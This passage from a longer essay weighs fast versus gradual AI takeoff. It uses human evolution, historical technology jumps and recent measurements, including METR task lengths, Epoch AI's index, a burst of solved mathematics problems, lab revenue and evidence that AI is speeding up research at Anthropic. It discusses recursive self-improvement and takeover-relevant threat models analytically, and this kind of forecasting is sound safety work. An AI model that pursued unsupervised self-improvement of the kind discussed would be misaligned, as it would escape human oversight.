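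If the starting probability in the earlier calculation were 14 per cent, the human case would raise it to at most 35 per cent with *p* at 0.3, and at most 77 per cent with *p* at 0.05. Using 14 per cent requires the big assumption that a jump in a technology and an inherently abrupt gain in intelligence are the same kind of event.

The study gives some support to the view that AI will progress more smoothly than that. Of the 16 trends that measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 69 per cent had a jump of a century or more, robust or not. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had one. Christiano would predict this, since people try harder to improve what they mainly care about. But six trends are very few, and some of them describe the same technology. The two trends involving AI, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten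 years.

AI Impacts concludes that none of the arguments it has examined, including the one from human evolution, is a convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology in general, where such jumps are rare. It regards the question as open.

There are also reasons to put AI among the exceptions. Grace lists several features of nuclear weapons that might explain their enormous jump. They used a newly discovered source of energy, governments spent vastly more on them than on earlier explosives research, and they need a critical mass of material. AI has also attracted very large investments, and Yudkowsky argues that it may have something like a critical mass.

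Aeroplanes show how a threshold can create a jump without any sudden invention. They got faster for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Long-range missiles later caused another jump, and Grace points out that anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted it. People may be able to predict an abrupt jump if they are watching the right trend, but nobody knows what that trend would have been for human origins.

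The study sets aside measures that rise from zero, so it would not count much of what makes human success look extraordinary, such as writing and metalworking. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability should also show up in some broader measure that people were already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is a reasonable answer for AI, which is entering an existing economy, but it is less helpful for the first cultural species, because broader measures such as population responded so late.

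### Historical analogies and causal models

These disagreements stem from a dispute about whether to forecast AI from similar past events or from a model of what causes progress. Hanson favours the first approach, known as the outside view. Psychologists have found that people are too optimistic about when they will finish their Christmas shopping, especially if they plan it in detail, and that they predict more accurately by recalling when they finished last year. In posts that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson warns that it is far too easy to invent new mechanisms and abstractions, and says we should test them on familiar subjects before relying on them for distant ones.

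Yudkowsky answers with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that even a perfectly regular pattern can fail when its causes change. Before 1976, economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Once the American central bank tried to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the old relationship shifted.

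Yudkowsky applies this to computer chips. He imagines that human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and that researchers who run on computers then take over. The next doubling takes 18 months, then nine, then four and a half. The total approaches 36 months, by which time speed would in theory be infinite. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that number, but he thinks almost any sensible model of chip design would predict some acceleration that the historical curve leaves out.

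He also complains that everyone who takes the outside view chooses different past events. Hanson compares AI with farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it with the steady improvement of computer chips, and one participant in an online discussion compares it with prophecies of a new world, none of which have come true. Yudkowsky suggests that the method works when a new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other. By that standard, it works well for Christmas shopping but poorly for AI.

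The same standard limits what anyone can learn by analogy from human evolution. Yudkowsky would say that he is using human evolution differently, as a fact that a causal model has to reproduce. Used this way, a single case can rule out some models, such as one that implies ten chimpanzees could replace a human thinker.

A single case can't do much to narrow down the remaining models. Suppose for illustration that a human is ten times as capable as a chimpanzee, with a brain three times the size. If ability is proportional to brain size, better design must account for the other factor of 3.3. If ability rises with the square of brain size, design accounts for a factor of only 1.1. Both models fit the human case exactly. But if an AI developer kept the same design and made the system a hundred times larger, the first model would predict a hundredfold gain in ability and the second a ten-thousandfold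 gain. Yudkowsky admits that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that his own makes only vague predictions. Hanson is therefore right to be cautious here, even if his choice of comparison isn't justified.

### When one instance is enough

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance sometimes settles a general question when thousands of others don't. If a careful chemist reports the properties of a new substance from one sample, we expect every other sample to behave the same way. Seeing any number of black crows gives much less assurance that all crows are black, because we already know that animals of one species often differ in colour, while samples of a pure substance rarely differ in their chemistry.

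A single case shows less about the others when cases vary, and minds surely vary more like crows than like samples of a chemical. We know of only one technological species and have little idea how much the paths to intelligence vary. If very different learning systems turned out to improve in much the same way as they grow, the human case would become much stronger evidence about AI, even if no new fossils were found.

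In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) raises a different problem with single cases. He criticises the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that whenever minds become more intelligent, they become better at designing other minds to the same degree. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat more capable than an average person and designed the computer. Thorstad objects that this example is only one point on the growth curve, so it can't show that growth will continue at the same rate. It also comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas.

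Thorstad adds that an implausible claim needs strong support before it deserves much credence. In the table at the start of this section, this means choosing a low starting probability. If that probability is 5 per cent, inherent abruptness is still unlikely after taking the human case into account when *p* is 0.3, but about as likely as not when *p* is 0.05.

However, he doubts that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is a bolder prediction than a single jump. Someone could agree with him and still expect a sudden gain near the human level. His complaint about early samples also doesn't apply to the human case, since brains had been evolving for some 500 million years before hominins appeared, giving selection plenty of time to find the easy improvements. But his point about sampling one part of the curve still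 applies, because human evolution reached our level and went no further.

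## What AI progress so far says about the rival readings

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hanson used human evolution to make different forecasts about the years before AI transforms the world. Yudkowsky thought that general AI might earn little until shortly before a leap in its abilities. Christiano expected crude versions to earn a lot first and to improve fairly steadily for years. Hanson expected many small innovations spread across the economy, with no project far ahead of the rest.

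These forecasts are compatible with many outcomes. Yudkowsky predicted little about the years before the final stage, so steady progress up to now can't refute him. Christiano allowed for jumps in neglected fields, and Hanson for an occasional large innovation. Even so, some developments since 2017 are hard to reconcile with specific claims each of them made.

### AlphaGo Zero

Earlier versions of DeepMind's Go program had learned from expert human games and used two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used a single network and learned without human games or hand-designed Go features. After three days of playing against itself, it had passed human level.

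Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate. Hanson had treated accumulated knowledge as the main obstacle to a sudden gain, yet the program used none of the centuries of human Go expertise and played better without it. Hanson had also expected AI to need components from a large market, but a single laboratory pulled ahead with a simple design. In about two years, and without self-improvement, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than all of them. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against that speed, because reality was more extreme than the position he had defended.

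Hanson replied that programmers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of these and doubted that it was the last one needed. He argued that most software relies on complicated combinations of tools, and that average progress across all fields had been so slow that human-level AI might take centuries. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that large innovations are rare and that most value comes from many small ones.

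As Hanson said, one program for one game was weak evidence about AI that can do everything. He thought the complexity of strong and broad systems, once they existed, would be better evidence. A reader who leaned towards his view proposed a similar test, which was whether AI systems would keep gaining ability over the long run without becoming more complicated.

Language models have come close to passing that test. Most of their breadth came from training broadly similar networks on more data with more computing power, although the products built on them also use many separate tools. This is evidence against Hanson's picture of intelligence, and his estimate of centuries now looks far too long. But it doesn't weaken his doubt that one project could outgrow the rest of the world, which AlphaGo Zero didn't test.

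Yudkowsky had to revise his views too. A few years after the Go exchange, he wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needs to start generalising. He concluded that scale alone might take AI past the human level, without the recursive self-improvement he had once thought necessary. That made it more plausible to him that AI could spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence, which brought him closer to Christiano's view.

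### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey of how test scores change as models grow. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they had about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. If abilities arrive this way, a dangerous one could appear without warning.

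Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, in which they argued that the apparent jumps came from the scoring. The arithmetic test gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability *p*⁵, so as *p* rises from 60 to 90 per cent, the score rises from 8 to 59 per cent. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also made image models appear to jump by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

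Their reply explains where many of the jumps came from, but the harsh score is often the one that matters. For example, a payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. The smooth score is useful because it lets people anticipate jumps in the harsh one. Scoring may not explain every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their error at predicting text fell below a certain threshold, even when the score gave partial credit.

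### Task length and the capability index

METR usually measures a model by the length of task, in human working time, that it can finish with a 50% success rate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that this length had doubled a little less than twice a year on software tasks from 2019 to 2025. The best model at the end of that period managed about five hours. In January 2026 she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured a new model at about 12 hours. But the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours, because the test had too few long tasks left to separate the best models.

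METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Whether that is a break in trend depends on the baseline. It is much faster than the average for 2019 to 2025, but barely faster than the four-month doubling that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original plot.

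Even on the slower baseline, this is not a jump by AI Impacts' test, which requires progress to come at least ten years early. Going from five hours to forty takes three doublings, which would have taken a little over a year and a half at the old pace. It took under a year, so the progress came less than a year early.

But that test is very hard to pass in a field that already moves this fast. Ten years of progress at the old pace would be at least 18 doublings, so a model would have to jump from five-hour tasks to tasks that would occupy one person for more than six hundred years. A much smaller jump could still surprise everyone, so the absence of a ten-year jump is only mildly reassuring.

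The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the highest score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. The faster line began at 137, so it would reach about 165 after two years. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

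The index therefore shows a clear change of pace in 2024 and, among public models, little sign of another. A change of method sped up progress in several fields, which is a mild form of what Yudkowsky expected, but the line became steeper without a leap. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to work whose results are hard to check. The index is also an average, so it can hide a jump in a single field. GPT-6 Astra's scores differed by field, with 170 on the mathematics tests and 164 on software engineering, where a rival scored 167.

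Robot control looks more abrupt. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks control systems by their odds of beating a reference system. The leading system's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and then more than ninefold in three months, a gain that would have taken about two and a half years at the earlier rate. On precision tasks, the odds showed no measurable progress for a year and then rose 21-fold. The two leading systems are general language models, and they rank above every system designed specifically for robots.

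This is the best recent example of ability in one field carrying over to another, and it would support Yudkowsky's reading if the developers had given robots little attention. If they had just started training their models for robots, it would be the kind of jump Christiano expects in a neglected field. Playground, whose business is running the index, reports that robots are still slow and fail most real-world tasks.

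### Mathematics

The most abrupt change so far has been in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 had been solved in the 34 years to 2025. At the average rate for those 34 years, solving 32 would have taken more than 34 years, so the latest six months put progress at least 33 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts would call that a moderate discontinuity.

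Counts like this need care, because problems can change status for other reasons. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the keeper of a well-known list of Paul Erdős's problems marked 111 of them as solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without the keeper knowing. Such delays can hardly explain the solution of famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder dates to 20 November 2026. In mid-2025, the news was that AI matched the best high-school students.

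Steady progress can produce a burst like this one. A list of open problems contains only what people have failed to solve, so an AI somewhat worse than the best mathematicians will solve almost none of them, however fast it is improving, while one that is slightly better may solve many. Suppose ability rises by 10 points a year, the best mathematicians are at 100, and the open problems are spread evenly from 100 to 150. An AI that rises from 80 to 100 over two years solves none of them, but a year later, at 110, it can solve a fifth.

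The number of attempts matters too. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had posed to an unreleased model, a success rate of 9 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. A mathematician with that success rate would be brilliant but would not try 4,000 problems. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

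A burst of theorems falls far short of a jump in power over the world. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects people who understood the new ideas would find some.

### Revenue and world output

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold. That is hard to reconcile with the view that general AI loses to specialised systems at every profitable task until shortly before it can take over. Christiano was right that crude general systems would find paying customers, and programming and research assistance were among their first jobs, as he suggested. Revenue has grown faster than in his example, in which a programming assistant's revenue doubles every year.

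Revenue growth across the industry has also sped up. By Todd's estimate, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration may come from the faster-growing Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total. If one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another earns 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth speeds up. Average hominin brain size likewise rose partly because larger-brained species replaced smaller-brained ones.

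Continued acceleration in combined revenue depends on Anthropic keeping up its growth rate once it earns most of that revenue. Even if it does, its growing share can't raise the combined growth rate above tenfold a year, so faster growth would mean that at least one company's own growth had sped up.

AI has barely affected world output, which is still growing at about its usual 3 per cent a year, since even very fast growth in a small industry adds little to the whole economy. Revenue probably understates what customers gain, because competition keeps prices down, but those extra gains haven't visibly raised growth either. Neither Christiano's four-year doubling nor the one-year doubling he expects to follow it has visibly begun. Yudkowsky predicted that growth would stay near its usual rate almost to the end, and Christiano would also expect ordinary growth at this stage.

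### Does this repeat the human pattern?

The table compares each recent gain with an earlier trend, as though all the extra progress had come at once.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Lead over the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks | a little under 2 doublings a year | about 3 doublings a year | less than a year |
| Epoch AI's index | 6 points a year, without long reasoning | 14 points a year for two years | about 2.7 years |
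| Robot control | 2.4-fold in a year | 9-fold in three months | about 2.3 years |
| The 100 most-discussed mathematics problems | fewer than 32 in 34 years | 32 in six months | at least 33 years |
| World output | about 3 per cent a year | about the same | none |

As with human origins, the measures closest to ability changed more smoothly than one of the measures of effect. But the causes seem to differ. Humans spent almost 300,000 years accumulating knowledge and tools before their population grew rapidly. AI models had human mathematics in their training data from the start, and they went from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis in well under two years. Mathematics changed suddenly because AI passed a level that people had already reached. Similarly, the first nonstop flights across the Atlantic broke the speed record for crossing it because aeroplanes' range had slowly grown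 long enough.

If other fields have similar thresholds, we should expect a series of local jumps at different dates, each fairly predictable to anyone tracking the right ability. That pattern would support Hanson's and Christiano's views more than Yudkowsky's. A jump across every field at once would require either a threshold they all share or effects that feed on themselves, as culture did. Such feedback is most likely to appear first in AI research.

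### AI's contribution to AI research

From August to October 2026, a team from METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave the team data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and the team interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and the team tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance.

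Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the tests are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4-fold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

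Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that from public models alone, one could argue for a single step up with the release of Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks that account no longer works once unreleased internal models are included. This matters for the takeoff debate because progress returns to its old rate after a single step, whereas with feedback each gain should make the next one come sooner.

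Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a doubling of progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from growth in computing power. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier progress. If computing power grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour.

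The same arithmetic gives very different answers across METR's range:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 times as much |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 3 | 9 times |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 times |

Cotra settles on about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own boost at about twelve.

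A tenfold boost is hard to reconcile with the weaknesses METR found elsewhere. If a tenth of a researcher's work gets no faster, total output can't rise more than tenfold even if everything else becomes instant. A reader of Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's coding data makes the same point about programming. If half of the original work wasn't coding, and every result needs both kinds of work, instant coding can at most double output. In METR's own tests, staff asked models to design new evaluations and, Newsroom America reports, considered none of the designs useful. So either the internal models have better judgement than the public ones, or research at Anthropic needs less judgement than one would think, or the true boost is well below tenfold.

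These estimates also bear on the returns on cognitive investment in AI research, although they come from a simple model, not direct measurement. On Cotra's assumptions, about ten times the labour yields twice the progress. This looks a lot like the world Yudkowsky used hominin brains to argue against, in which each equal gain takes ten times as much effort as the last. But AI research supplies its own labour. If better models multiply researchers' output by another factor of ten soon enough, progress can double again despite the poor returns. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but one year of data would be equally consistent with progress staying at twice its old speed.

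### Recent verdicts

Most people who follow these measurements closely have concluded that their expectations were too low. Cotra wrote in March 2026 that her January forecasts already felt much too conservative, and in November she called METR's report on Anthropic the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent this year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and he argues that anyone who was surprised had made a mistake earlier.

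Most gradualists now seem to have expected a smooth curve of AI progress but drawn it too low. They can correct that error about speed and keep their theory about the curve's shape. Christiano's expectations about the years before takeoff have held up best, since large revenue and useful research assistants came first and the broad measures of ability stayed close to smooth curves. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth than Hanson about how simple and general the successful designs would be.

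In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares still argue for a sudden leap at a hidden threshold. Their view is consistent with every smooth AI trend so far, since hominin brain size also grew smoothly. Their position is therefore hard to refute with current data, which also give little reason to adopt it.

### What the record can't yet test

No AI system has yet improved itself without people choosing much of the direction, so nobody has observed the loop that Yudkowsky's equation depends on. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of overall progress before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks the evidence shows that the company has already crossed it. METR's separate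 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but that they had plausibly passed the company's early warning threshold.

Tests also cover judgement much less well than programming and mathematics. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that AI could not yet do the organisation's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for its employees in a test that included newer models. If judgement is the last missing component of a general mechanism, its arrival could matter far more than any gain so far, but models should pick it up piece by piece if it is a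 loose collection of skills. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, which will make it harder to tell in time which of these possibilities is right.

It is also unclear whether one project could get far ahead of the others. In October 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's just below them. The best freely downloadable model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. This is close to the crowded field Hanson expected. But public rankings leave out unreleased models, which matter most if AI is doing the research. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. How long such secrets last will help determine whether AI progress resembles the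 spread of farming, which neighbours could copy, or human evolution, in which chimpanzees couldn't copy the genes that made humans successful. So far nobody outside the companies can measure how long the secrets last.
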